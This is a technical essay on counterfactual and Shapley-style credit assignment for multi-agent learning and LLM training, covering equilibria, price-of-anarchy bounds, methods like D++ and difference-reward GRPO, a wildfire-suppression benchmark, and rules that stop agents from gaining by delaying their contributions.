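The parallel is imperfect because Clarke's comparison lets the group decide again without the missing person, whereas counterfactual credit usually holds the other agents to what they actually did. When A and B work on the three-agent job and C idles, A's credit is 12 before costs. If the others could reorganise, C would step in, and A's contribution would fall to 0. A controls neither baseline, so both give A rewards that agree with the team's, but they differ in how they measure the team's need for A.

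The more important limit is that a team of agents has no mechanism to find the best option for the group. Groves payments rely on one, which is why honest reporting is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Without it, whether A should work depends on whether B and C do.

Some baselines that satisfy the proof are much better for learning than others. Wolpert and colleagues also simulated 100 people who each pick three of four formats for their home music systems and are happier when their friends pick the same ones. One baseline was a person who picks no format, which Wolpert and colleagues describe as essentially the Groves mechanism, and another was a person who picks all four. The second did better by a factor of more than 100, probably because picking all four is close to any real choice, so more of the noise from other people's choices cancels.

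### The best outcome is always an equilibrium

A game is an exact potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone switches action. By the proof above, counterfactual credit creates such a game, with potential $G$. The main consequence, which Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) draw in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, is that the best outcome for the team is always an equilibrium. When $G$ is at its maximum, no agent can raise it by switching, so no agent can raise its own credit.

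A potential also rules out endless cycling. If agents switch actions one at a time, and only when they gain, each switch raises $G$. With finitely many combinations of actions, the switching must end at an equilibrium. Li and colleagues prove a rough counterpart for language models trained in turns. The team's expected score never falls if each update to one model is small enough and its estimated benefit is large enough to exceed the error in the estimate. They call this a sanity check because practical training methods only approximate these conditions.

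Shapley credit also creates a potential game, but the potential is not the team's net result, so the team's best outcome may not be an equilibrium. In the job with a cost of 1, the team gets its best net result, 10, when two agents work. Under Shapley credit, the idle agent gains by joining them because it receives 4 in credit for work that costs 1, but the team's net result drops to 9.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied games in which agents choose among resources and a rule divides the value produced at each one. They proved that any rule that guarantees an equilibrium in every such game is equivalent to a weighted Shapley value, possibly calculated from a different value function, and also to a weighted form of marginal contribution. All these rules create potential games (in a slightly looser, weighted sense), so a designer can't give up the potential and still guarantee an equilibrium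 in every such game.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs five things to be true:

1. The agent's action doesn't affect the baseline.
2. The agent gets its full credit, with no further adjustment that depends on its action.
3. The set of agents is fixed.
4. The other agents don't react to the agent's action.
5. The trainer measures the counterfactual outcome correctly.

The agreement assumes that an agent's actions don't affect the baseline, which is the imagined outcome used to calculate its credit. An agent that can make the baseline worse can raise its credit without helping anyone. The assumption can also fail by accident in a task with several steps, because an action changes the situation in which later comparisons are made. Suppose agent A can open a gate at step 1, which lowers the team's reward by 1, and a teammate earns 10 at step 2 if the gate is open. Opening the gate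 gains the team 9 overall. But at step 2 the gate is already open in both the actual and the imagined outcome, so the team earns 10 whatever A does then, and A's credit is 0. A's credits therefore reflect only the loss at step 1, and an agent that maximises their sum leaves the gate shut.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* has this gap in its proof. The paper argues that summing step-by-step credits leaves the average update unchanged, and concludes that its method, Dr.Reinforce, converges to a local optimum of the team reward. The argument treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, but that sum includes rewards in later states, which the current action can change, as it does in the gate example. COMA doesn't have this problem because its critic predicts all future reward, so the comparison at step 1 already includes the teammate's 10.

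An average-action baseline leads to the right updates only if the trainer holds the baseline fixed while computing each one, as policy-gradient methods do. If the baseline changed with the policy, an agent would earn an average credit of zero whether it always worked or always idled.

**Full credit.** Suppose the agents themselves bear the cost of working, and a designer pays only 5 per cent of each credit, perhaps to stay within a fixed budget. A worker without whom the job would fail then gets 0.6 (5 per cent of 12) for work that costs 1, and does better to stop. CCPO also falls outside the proof because it squashes credits to between −1 and 1, so a credit no longer changes by the same amount as the team's score.

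Subtracting a group average can weaken or cancel part of the reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which one language model gives several answers to the same question and the reward depends on the whole group, for instance through a bonus for variety. Each answer corresponds to an agent. GRPO scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average. With two answers, this is half the difference between their rewards, so a bonus that both receive for being different cancels out. With four answers, the bonus keeps a third of its proper weight, and with eight, three sevenths.

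The reason is that the group average contains the rewards of the other answers, which this answer affects. Gao and colleagues prove that in a group of $K$, GRPO gives an answer's effect on the others a weight of $-1/(K-1)$, where the team's objective gives it $+1$. In other words, it rewards an answer for lowering its neighbours' scores. Their correction is a difference reward:

$$A_k = R(\text{group}) - \tfrac{K}{K-1}\, R(\text{group without } k),$$

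where $R$ is the group's total reward. The multiplier does no harm because it applies to a term that answer $k$ can't affect. They tested both methods on survey questions, where the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. GRPO with two answers per question collapsed onto the majority opinion and raised the error to 0.49, while the difference reward cut it to 0.08.

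The proof applies to a fixed set of agents. It compares actions one agent at a time, so it doesn't show which agents to keep on the team. If all three agents are working and each has zero credit, a designer who removes every agent with zero credit will have nobody left to do the job.

**No reactions.** If a teammate sees what $i$ does and responds, $z_{-i}$ differs before and after the switch, and $G(z_{-i})$ no longer cancels. The trainer can repair this by starting the imagined run just before agent $i$ acts and letting the teammates respond there too. The imagined outcome then doesn't depend on what $i$ actually did. (An agent that can choose *when* to act has further options, such as waiting to see whether someone else does the work.)

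Rewards alone can't supply a correct counterfactual. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) constructs two systems in which two agents each output 0 or 1 at random. One system uses the first agent's output as its reward, and the other uses the second agent's. Both systems earn 1 half the time, so their rewards look the same, even though the first agent has no effect on the reward in the second system. A trainer needs at least a record of which agent did what, and preferably the ability to re-run the team. CCPO re-runs it with an agent removed. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) objects that removing an agent introduces a shift, and instead re-runs language-model teams from their saved text with every agent still in place.

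### Measuring credit in simulated wildfires

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) provides the best test of whether trained critics estimate counterfactuals correctly. It uses a simulator built for this purpose, in which Moghaddasi trained four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft to contain a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can replay any moment with one agent's action changed and the same random events, which removes most of the luck from the comparison.

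Moghaddasi trained teams with the same learning algorithm and different rewards, over eight random seeds. The burn score measures how long the cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better. The score was 26.6 per cent with the team reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards from replay, and difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs. They also did better in all eight against a simpler individual reward, which agents received for treating cells on or next to the fire. An individual reward therefore has to be a reasonable measure of what the agent contributed.

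Credit from a critic like COMA's did no better than the team reward. Four trained critics explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the team's total reward, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training. A small error in predicting the team's total can be much larger than one agent's effect on it. Even with 256 replays per action, the replay measurements were too noisy to rank one agent's actions, so the results concern the size of the credit and not its ranking.

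The winning difference reward doesn't meet the proof's conditions because, as with the gate, it leaves out an action's delayed benefits. It counts only the burning that an agent prevents in the current step, so a crew that clears a strip of ground gets no credit for the forest the strip saves ten steps later. Difference rewards still did much better than the team reward, which leaves out nothing but is far noisier. This suggests that, at least in this task, reducing noise mattered more than matching the team's outcome exactly.

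### How bad an equilibrium can be

Even when every assumption holds, counterfactual credit and the team's outcome agree only on changes to one agent's choice at a time. The three-agent team can therefore stay stuck at "nobody works", which is worth 0, when it could have had 10.

What the agents learn depends on how often they work at the start. Suppose each works with probability $p$. An agent's work makes the difference when exactly one of the other two is working, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, so working rather than not working gains the agent $24p(1-p) - 1$ on average. This is positive when $p$ is between about 4 and 96 per cent. Agents that begin by working half the time therefore learn to work more, while those that begin below about 4 per cent learn to stop under counterfactual credit, as they do under the team reward.

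Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that when agents' contributions are substitutes, meaning each is worth less the more others contribute, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible value. In the terms of *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), the price of anarchy is at most 2. The result also requires that extra contributions never reduce the total, that each agent's reward is at least its marginal contribution, and that the rewards together don't exceed the total. Counterfactual credit meets both conditions on rewards whenever contributions are substitutes.

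The proof takes one line. Let $a$ be an equilibrium, $o$ the best set of actions, and $V$ the team's value, with $V = 0$ when nobody contributes. Then

$$V(o) \le V(a \cup o) \le V(a) + \sum_i \bigl[V(a_{-i} \cup \{o_i\}) - V(a_{-i})\bigr] \le V(a) + \sum_i \bigl[V(a) - V(a_{-i})\bigr] \le 2V(a).$$

Adding the best actions to the equilibrium ones can't reduce the value (the first step). Because contributions are substitutes, each $o_i$ adds no more than it would if agent $i$ had switched to it from $a_i$ (the second). No switch raises the value at an equilibrium, so each of those gains is at most the agent's current credit (the third). The credits sum to no more than the total, again because contributions are substitutes (the fourth).

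A small case shows that the bound can't be improved. Two sites are worth 1 each to a team of two robots. Robot 1 can visit either site, and robot 2 can visit the first or stay at home. If robot 1 visits the first site and robot 2 stays at home, the team gets 1. Robot 1 would earn no more at the second site, and robot 2 would add nothing by going to the first, so neither has a reason to move. But the team would get 2 if robot 1 visited the second site and robot 2 visited the first. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* shows that the worst case remains a half when each agent's reward mixes its own payoff with the team's result, as SHARP's reward does.

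Giving agents less than full credit weakens the guarantee. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) reports that if each agent gets at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its marginal contribution, equilibria achieve at least $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$ of the best value, or a third when $\gamma = 1/2$.

A reward that doesn't exactly match the team's goal can have a better worst case. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, consider vehicles that choose targets, each with the same chance of success. If a target is worth 10 and the chance is one half, the first vehicle adds 5 in expected value, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Rewarding each vehicle with its marginal contribution guarantees half the best value. Paccagnan and colleagues adjust each vehicle's reward according to how many others chose its target, and get a guarantee well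 above a half. However, the adjusted rewards no longer match the team's goal exactly, so the best outcome is no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

None of this helps with complements, where each contribution is worth more the more others contribute. In the three-agent job, the first worker adds nothing and the second adds 12, and in the worst equilibrium nobody works, so the team achieves none of the possible value. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* shows that, even for complements, full credit secures at least half the best value in any equilibrium where no group of agents can gain by a joint change. This rules out the equilibrium where nobody works, because two agents would both gain by starting at once. However, agents that learn separately can't arrange a joint change and can only make one by chance.

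### Tasks that need several agents at once

Agents trying actions at random can take a very long time to find a combination that succeeds. Suppose a job needs six agents to take the same action at the same moment, and each independently tries that action one time in ten. All six will do so in only one attempt in a million, on average. In every other attempt, the team reward and every agent's counterfactual credit are both 0. The two rewards agree, but an agent that took the right action can't learn that from either of them.

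Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed crediting an agent with what it could have achieved alongside copies of itself. With $n$ imagined copies of agent $i$, the credit is

$$D^{n}_{++}(i) = \frac{G(z \text{ with } n \text{ copies of } i \text{ added}) - G(z)}{n}.$$

Setting $n = -1$ removes the agent instead of adding copies and gives back the ordinary counterfactual credit. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, set out the procedure for a team of $N$:

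1. Calculate the ordinary credit, and the credit with $N - 1$ copies.
2. If the copies don't give a higher credit, use the ordinary one.
3. Otherwise add copies one at a time, and use the first credit that is higher than the one before it.

In the three-agent job without costs, an agent that works alone has an ordinary credit of 0. One imagined copy completes the job, so D++ gives the agent 12. Once two agents are actually working, further copies add nothing, and each agent gets its ordinary credit of 12. The procedure has to keep the ordinary credit because agents would otherwise lose their reward as soon as they succeeded. Dividing by $n$, the number of imagined copies, makes nearly complete tasks more attractive. For a lone worker, a job worth 12 that needs three agents gives a credit of 6, and one that needs six gives 2.4.

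Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ on simulated robots that earn a reward for observing targets. In two of their set-ups, 12 robots shared 10 targets, and a target counted only if three robots observed it, or six in the harder version. Each robot had a population of small neural networks as candidate controllers. Training mutated these networks, tested them in random teams and kept those with the highest credit. D++ outperformed both the team reward and ordinary counterfactual credit. Ordinary counterfactual credit did worse as targets required more observers.

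The method gives up the agreement between the two rewards to get this signal. With a cost of 1, a lone worker in the three-agent job nets 11 under D++ while the team is worse off by 1. This helps here because it removes the "nobody works" equilibrium and draws in a second worker. But the same rule also rewards agents for starting tasks that nobody will finish. Zerbel and Tumer give the example of a hexagonal structure that needs six observers, one per side, next to a triangular one that needs only three. They add a supervisor that replaces the imagined copies with partners it chooses. It can choose partners that do nothing at the hexagon, so a robot waiting there earns no credit.

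Hypothetical copies of an agent are also the wrong partners in a mixed team, where a task may need a digger and a camera rather than two diggers. A later method from Oregon State University learns which kinds of hypothetical partner to use, and it outperformed choosing them at random by more than 40 per cent.

D++ needs a way to score imagined teams. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) avoids this need by applying the counterfactual to exploration instead of to the outcome. At each step, the method compares what all the agents currently observe with a version in which one agent's observation is unchanged from the step before. It estimates how likely each version is, given what the team has seen so far, by counting similar past observations. The difference becomes a bonus for that agent, on top of the team reward. Aydeniz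 and colleagues describe the bonus as favouring observations that fit with those of teammates. The printed algorithm, though, flips the sign of the difference before adding the bonus, so agents receive more for observations that are rarer than their previous ones.

Their hardest test had a single distant target that all the rovers in a team of three, four, five or six had to observe together. The team received its reward only at the end of a 50-step episode, 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not. In 10 runs of each set-up, agents with a bonus for the novelty of their own observations failed to observe the target and tended to cluster in the same places. Agents with the counterfactual bonus learned to reach it together. Mixing the two bonuses helped most when there were two targets and more rovers than a target needed, conditions that made early success by luck more likely. The tests compared the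 counterfactual bonus with individual exploration bonuses, not with D++, so they don't show which of the two counterfactual methods is better.

### How often one agent is pivotal

An agent's credit can also be zero because too many others are doing the same thing. Suppose 101 language models vote on which of two answers is right, and the team earns 1 if the majority is correct. One model's vote matters only if the other 100 split evenly. If they vote at random, the probability is

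$$\binom{100}{50}\Big/ 2^{100} \approx 0.080,$$

or about 8 per cent. For a large even number $n$ of other voters it is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so with 10,000 others it falls to 0.8 per cent.

A correct vote, compared with a wrong one, earns a credit of 1 in those 8 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. Under the team reward, the team wins 54 per cent of the time when the model's vote is correct and 46 per cent when it is wrong. The average advantage of a correct vote is 8 percentage points under both rewards, consistent with the proof. But the model needs about 13 times as many votes to learn this advantage equally well from the team reward, by the same calculation as for the three-agent job.

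Both rewards give a model less incentive to be right as the rest of the team becomes more accurate. If each of the other models is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right in about 98 per cent of votes, and a single model is pivotal in only 1 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy, it is pivotal about once in 77,000 votes, so it has almost nothing to gain from being right under either reward.

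These figures assume that the models err independently, which is unlikely for copies of the same model. Suppose each model is right 90 per cent of the time on the easy half of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the hard half. Average accuracy is then 50 per cent, the same as for random voting, but the other models' votes almost never split evenly. The team gets nearly every hard question wrong, and a model that changed its answer alone would almost never earn credit for it.

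## Waiting to be the one who completes the task

The proof that counterfactual credit agrees with the team reward compares an agent's possible actions while the other agents' actions stay the same. Waiting doesn't fit that comparison, because an agent waits in the hope that another will act in the meantime. Whether it gains by waiting depends on when the credit arrives and on whether the agents' contributions are substitutes or complements.

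Suppose two agents, A and B, could do a job worth 12, and an agent that works loses 3 from its own reward. Each can see whether the other has started. In one version, the job needs only one worker, and A works while B waits. In the other, the job needs both, and A starts before B. The entries below show each agent's reward after any such loss.

| Reward | One is enough: A works | One is enough: B waits | Needs both: A goes first | Needs both: B goes second |
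|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Counterfactual credit, computed at the end | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley credit, computed at the end | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Arrival payment | 9 | 0 | −3 | 9 |

An arrival payment pays each agent only once, when it joins, for the value its joining adds. If the job needs both agents and A joins first, A's arrival adds nothing and B's adds 12. Each agent would rather go second, and since going first means losing 3, neither starts. Credit computed at the end avoids this problem because both agents have already worked and the calculation ignores who joined first.

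When one worker is enough, only the team reward makes agents wait, because B ends up 3 better off than A. Under the other three rewards B gets nothing, so each agent has a reason to hurry. But if both start at the same moment and each does the whole job, both are redundant, and counterfactual credit leaves each with −3.

### Leaving the work to someone else

Suppose two agents work under the team reward, and an hour's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 5 per cent. An agent that works now gets a net reward of 9, so it loses 0.45 by waiting an hour. It gains 3 if the other agent starts first. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss when the other agent has a 15 per cent chance per hour of starting. If both start at that rate, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and the job begins after an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

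With ten agents the average wait is six hours, almost twice as long as with two. Each agent weighs what it loses by delaying against the chance that any of the other nine starts, and that combined chance only has to be 15 per cent. There are also equilibria without delay, in which one agent always does the job at once and the others rely on it. But agents that all follow the same policy have no obvious way to settle which of them that should be.

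*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) finds the same pattern in a more realistic project, where nobody knows how long the work will take or whether it can succeed, and the agents can't observe each other's effort. Free-riding makes them postpone work as well as do less of it, since work left until tomorrow is unnecessary if a colleague succeeds today. The delay grows with the number of agents, as in the example above. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

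Georgiadis (2014) shows in *Projects and Team Dynamics* that when a group's project pays off only on completion, agents work harder the closer it is to completion. A burst of activity near the end of a team's log therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents were waiting for each other or trying to be the one who finished.

If an agent can commit itself, refusing in advance is a stronger option than waiting. Suppose one resident would spend up to 10 on a local park if nobody else paid, and a neighbour would spend up to 8. If they decide at the same time, the keener resident pays 10 and the neighbour pays nothing. If the keener resident can go first and irrevocably give nothing, the neighbour pays 8. The park gets less, but the keener resident saves 10. Hal Varian set out this argument in 1994, and *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested it with people in pairs.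 As predicted, total contributions were lower when people contributed in turn. However, those who went second sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, so people who went first gave more than the theory predicts and had no advantage. An agent trained only to maximise its own reward would have no reason to punish in this way unless doing so increased its reward in later rounds.

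Charity funders can be in the same position, which the charity recommender GiveWell has called the "giver's dilemma". Two donors would each be willing to fill a charity's funding gap alone, but each would rather spend its money elsewhere and let the other fill the gap. Both therefore have a reason to wait to see what the other does.

Asking what would have happened otherwise doesn't necessarily resolve the dilemma. A donor who expects the other to step in will conclude that its own gift makes no difference to the charity. The same thing can happen in training, depending on the baseline. The table holds B's action fixed, so A gets 12 for doing the job alone. If the trainer instead re-runs the job without A and lets B respond, and B takes over with probability $q$, then A's credit is

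$$12 - 12q = 12(1-q).$$

This covers A's cost of 3 only if $q$ is below three quarters. So counterfactual credit makes agents hurry when the trainer holds the others' actions fixed, or when nobody else is likely to take over. An agent will still wait if it has a reliable colleague and the baseline lets that colleague react.

### Paying agents as they arrive

A trainer could create arrival rewards unintentionally by keeping a running measure of progress and crediting each increase to the agent that has just acted. In the job that needs both agents, the measure stays at 0 when the first one works and rises to 12 when the second one does, so the second agent gets all the credit.

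Forecasting the final result moves some of the credit to agents that act earlier. COSAC, for example, credits each agent with the change in the expected reward once it has acted. Suppose a team earns 12 only if both A and B work, and each works half the time. The expected reward is 3 at the start, 6 once A has worked and 12 once B has too. A's credit is 3 and B's is 6, so going second is still better. If B always worked after A did, A's work would raise the expected reward from 6 to 12, and A would get all the credit. COSAC's agents can't choose their place in the order, but an agent that could would prefer to go second until its teammates became reliable.

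Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games*, worked out the general theory. In what they call an online cooperative game, agents arrive one at a time, and after each arrival a rule must divide the value created so far among those present. The rule doesn't know who will come later or whether anyone will. Ge and colleagues ask for three things:

- **Early arrival:** if the others keep their order, an agent never gets more by coming later.
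- **Staying:** an agent's total share never falls when someone else joins.
- **Shapley fairness:** if the order is random, each agent's average share equals its Shapley value.

If Shapley credit is recalculated for whoever is present, nobody gains by waiting, because the final shares don't depend on the order of arrival. But the rule can give an agent a reason to leave when another joins. Suppose A alone can produce 3, B alone 2, and the two together 4. A gets 3 on arriving alone but only 2.5 once B has joined.

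Arrival payments have the opposite fault. No agent ever has to give anything back, and the average over random orders is the Shapley value by definition, but an agent can earn more by waiting. Suppose a third agent, C, can produce 1 alone and 5 together with A. Then A gets 3 for arriving first and 5 − 1 = 4 for arriving after C. Ge and colleagues prove that arrival payments never reward delay if contributions are substitutes, and that they reward it in at least some situation in every other case. An agent that lets another go ahead is paid for its contribution to a larger team instead of a smaller one, and with substitutes its contribution to the larger team can't be bigger.

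### Paying the first critical player

For jobs that either succeed or fail, Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. When an arrival first turns failure into success, each agent present without which the job would still fail is a critical player. The critical players are exactly the agents that would be pivotal at that moment, and they always include the newest arrival. Arrival payments give everything to the newest arrival, so a critical player that came earlier gets nothing and might have done better by arriving last. The new rule gives everything to the critical player that arrived first.

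In the three-agent job, the first two agents to arrive are both critical, and the first of them gets the full 12. An agent gains nothing by delaying and may lose first place. If the agents arrive in random order, each comes first a third of the time, so its average is 4, the same as its Shapley credit.

The averages match in other jobs too. In some orders, the rule pays an early critical agent where arrival payments would have paid the agent that completed the job. If those two agents swap places and everyone else stays in place, the same agents are present at the moment of success and the same ones are critical, but the rule now pays the agent that completed the job in the original order. Every order has exactly one partner of this kind, so over all orders both rules pay each agent the same amount.

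The obvious problem is that the second worker gets nothing. Ge and colleagues' players decide only when to join, and joining costs them nothing. But if work costs 3, as in the opening table, the second worker would lose 3 by joining, and the job would stall one step later than under arrival payments. (By Holmström's theorem, a related gap in incentives arises whenever a team shares out exactly what it produces.) Zhao (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival*, raises the same concern about start-up finance. An investor puts in money, so a rule can't give all the gain from that investment to an earlier investor.

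One way to soften the rule is to split the value equally among the critical players. Both workers in the three-agent job then get 6, which covers their costs. But Ge, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, show that equal splitting can bring the delay back. In their example, a job needs A, B and either C or D. If they arrive in the order C, A, B, D, the job succeeds when B arrives, and C, A and B are all critical, so each gets a third. If B waits until D has arrived, C is no longer critical, because D could replace it. Only A and B then share the reward, so waiting raises B's share from a third to a half.

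The fix is a rule that moves B forward past anyone who isn't critical, in this case D, and gives B the third it would have received in that position. A gets the other two thirds. B no longer gains by waiting, but C still loses its share because of B's delay.

### When no rule can meet all three requirements

The first-critical-player rule can still reward delay. In Shapley's glove market, a pair of gloves sells for one dollar. Suppose Lena owns the only left glove, and Rob and Ruth each own a right glove. If they arrive in the order Rob, Lena, Ruth, then Lena completes the pair. Rob and Lena are both critical at that point, and Rob gets the dollar because he arrived first. If Lena waits until Ruth has also arrived, Lena gets the dollar, because Rob and Ruth can replace each other and only she is critical.

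No other rule can do better here. The argument takes a few steps:

1. Suppose Lena and Rob are the first two to arrive, in either order. The rule must divide the dollar at once, without knowing whether Ruth will ever come. To be Shapley-fair between two people who need each other equally, it has to give each of them an average of 50 cents over the two orders.
2. If Ruth then arrives, there is no new value. Nobody's share may fall, so Lena's can't rise either and stays as it was.
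3. The same goes for Lena and Ruth arriving first. So over the four orders in which Lena isn't last, Lena gets 50 cents on average.
4. Lena's Shapley value is two thirds of a dollar. To bring the average over all six orders up to that, the rule must give Lena $x$ dollars on average in the two orders in which Lena comes last, where

$$\frac{4 \cdot \tfrac12 + 2x}{6} = \frac23, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 1.$$

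Lena therefore gets the full dollar by coming last. In at least one order where Lena comes earlier, Lena gets less and so gains by waiting.

Ge and colleagues prove that this problem arises in a success-or-failure job exactly when some agent achieves nothing alone but would be the only critical member of some larger group. If any rule meets all three requirements in a success-or-failure job, the first-critical-player rule does too. With three agents, the glove market is the only problem case, apart from versions that only rename the agents.

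The problem therefore arises in jobs that mix substitutes and complements. It does not arise when all contributions are substitutes, when all are complements, or when only the number of workers matters. Rob and Ruth are substitutes for each other, but both are complements to Lena, so Lena gains by letting the substitutes accumulate. A team that needs its one planner and at least one of several interchangeable coders has the same structure.

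In those cases one requirement has to be dropped, and Shapley fairness is one candidate. According to Ge and colleagues, Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) dropped it and asked instead for incentives to take part, so that agents that contribute get a positive share. For example, a rule for the glove market could always split the dollar equally between Lena and whichever owner of a right glove came first. Lena gets 50 cents in every order, so she gains nothing by waiting, and Rob and Ruth each do best by coming early. Nobody's share ever falls, and whoever completes the pair gets something. But Lena loses the extra reward for being hard to replace: she now averages 50 cents instead of 67, while Rob and Ruth each average 25 instead of 17.

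### A stable division with an unstable path

Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, looks at teams in which all contributions are complements. Suppose a team of $|S|$ members produces

$$v(S) = |S|^2.$$

One agent produces 1, two together produce 4 and three together produce 9, so the first agent to join adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. By symmetry, each agent's Shapley credit is 3.

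Giving each agent 3 is stable as a final division. An agent that left would produce 1 instead of receiving 3, and a pair that left would produce 4 instead of receiving 6. No group can do better by itself, so the division is in what game theorists call the core. Shapley proved that this holds for all games in which contributions are complements.

If the same credit is paid out as each agent arrives, however, an agent can gain by waiting. In Lim's model, one of the agents still outside is picked at random and either enters or lets another go first. It can keep declining until it is the only one left, when it must enter. The first agent picked can take 1 immediately or, since the others always enter when picked, get 5 for certain by continuing to decline.

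Lim proves that in every game with complements, some agent gains by deferring at some point, unless the game is additive, meaning that each agent adds the same amount whoever else is there. Contributions that grow with the team make the final division stable, but they also make agents hold back. With substitutes, no agent ever gains by deferring.

Deferral has no price in this model, since someone else always enters and the payments don't shrink with time. Adding a price changes surprisingly little. Suppose each round of delay multiplies later payments by $\delta$. An agent that declines the first offer has an even chance of being picked next, when it can take 3, and otherwise enters last for 5. It prefers to enter at once only if

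$$1 \ge \tfrac12 \cdot 3\delta + \tfrac12 \cdot 5\delta^2,$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at most 0.4. A round of delay would have to destroy 60 per cent of the value before the first agent stopped waiting.

Lim's model also leaves out the worst outcome, in which all the agents reason the same way and none wants to go first. In the model, the other agents always accept, so the team still gets built, with one member arriving late.

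### Payments that telescope

Lim's repair is to give each agent an account and to pay out changes in its balance. The accounts of the agents present always add up to what they can produce together, and outsiders have a balance of 0. In the example, let every member of a team of size $|S|$ have a balance of $|S|$. The payments are then as follows:

| Event | To the first entrant | To the second | To the third | Total |
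|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent enters | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Second agent enters | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Third agent enters | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Sum** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **9** |

Each payment to an agent is the change in its balance, so the payments add up to its final balance, which is 3 no matter when it enters. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent about timing. If later payments are worth less, it prefers to enter early, because the first entrant receives part of its 3 sooner.

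In this example, Lim's formulas for three interchangeable agents also give these payments as the smallest change to arrival payments that removes the reason to wait. The first-critical-player rule would also remove it, but much more crudely. Ge and colleagues extend their rule to other value functions by splitting them into success-or-failure parts. Here the parts are worth 1 for having at least one agent, 3 for at least two and 5 for all three. The first agent to arrive is the first critical player in every part, so it collects all 9 and the other two get nothing, although the rule is fair on average.

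Lim proves that telescoping payments can deliver any division of the total without rewarding delay. This is compatible with the impossibility result for the glove market because Lim allows negative payments, while that result requires that nobody's share ever falls. If Lena and Rob each have 50 cents when Ruth arrives, and the final shares must be the Shapley values of 67, 17 and 17 cents, then Rob has to pay back 33 cents. One version of Lim's accounts recalculates Shapley credit after every arrival, a rule that Ge and colleagues considered and rejected.

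That objection is serious for people, since Rob might walk away with the 50 cents. It matters less for software in training, where a reward can be negative and an agent usually can't leave the run. An even simpler remedy is to compute the credit after the job is over, if the trainer can wait that long. Telescoping payments add up to the same total but also give the agents some feedback along the way.

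The accounts need careful design. Lim also studies a simpler arrangement, in which any part of the gain that doesn't go to the new entrant is divided equally among those already there. Suppose agents 1 and 2 produce 1 together and agent 3 contributes nothing to any team. The smallest change to arrival payments that removes the reason to wait then gives agents 1 and 2 an average of 11/24 each and agent 3 an average of 1/12. Agent 3 earns this just by being present when the useful agents arrive. Under Shapley credit it would get nothing, and agents 1 and 2 could do better by leaving together without it.

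### Sharing a cost instead of a value

Delay is easier to prevent when agents share a cost. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shirt factory whose cost per shirt falls as the production run grows, so customers have a reason to wait for others to order first. The three requirements carry over with the signs reversed, so arriving later must never lower an agent's share of the cost, and nobody's share may rise when another agent joins. Some rule meets all three requirements whenever the total cost never falls as the group grows.

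A rule that divides a value may not lower anyone's share, so the division is fixed once the full value is there. This is what constrained the rule in the glove market. When a rule divides a cost, shares may fall, so it can still shift the cost to someone who comes later, even after the total has stopped growing.

Suppose a service costs 1 if A uses it, or if B and C both do, and the agents arrive in the order A, B, C. A pays 1 when it arrives, and B pays nothing. When C arrives, the total cost is still 1, but C pays it and A gets a refund. The general method rearranges the order of arrival according to a fixed scheme and charges each agent the cost it would have added in the rearranged order. Each rearranged order comes from exactly one real order, so each agent's average charge over all orders is still its Shapley value. Most of the proof is about the hard part, which is finding a scheme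 that also rewards early arrival.

### Would trained agents wait?

The case that counterfactual rewards make AI agents wait rests on theory. Ge et al. and Lim prove what a player could gain by delaying, but they don't train any agents. Zhao lists collaborative machine learning as a possible application, including federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model. The players there are the organisations that supply data or models, and they might hold theirs back until others have contributed. Zhao calls for experiments with real participants but doesn't report any.

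Still, the theory makes a fairly definite prediction for agents that learn by trial and error. Return to the job that needs both A and B, with arrival payments and a cost of 3, and let the other agent start at the current step with probability $p$. If A starts now, it gets an average of 3 when the other agent starts too (assuming a coin toss decides who counts as second) and −3 when it doesn't, which comes to

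$$3p - 3(1-p) = 6p - 3.$$

If A waits one step, it can get 9 by joining when the other agent has started and do nothing otherwise, so it gets at least $9p$. Waiting is therefore better whatever $p$ is. Only teams that worked very rarely at the start fell into the "nobody works" trap in the previous section, but even a team that worked most of the time at the start would fall into this one, as long as its agents could see who had started and always had a later chance to join.

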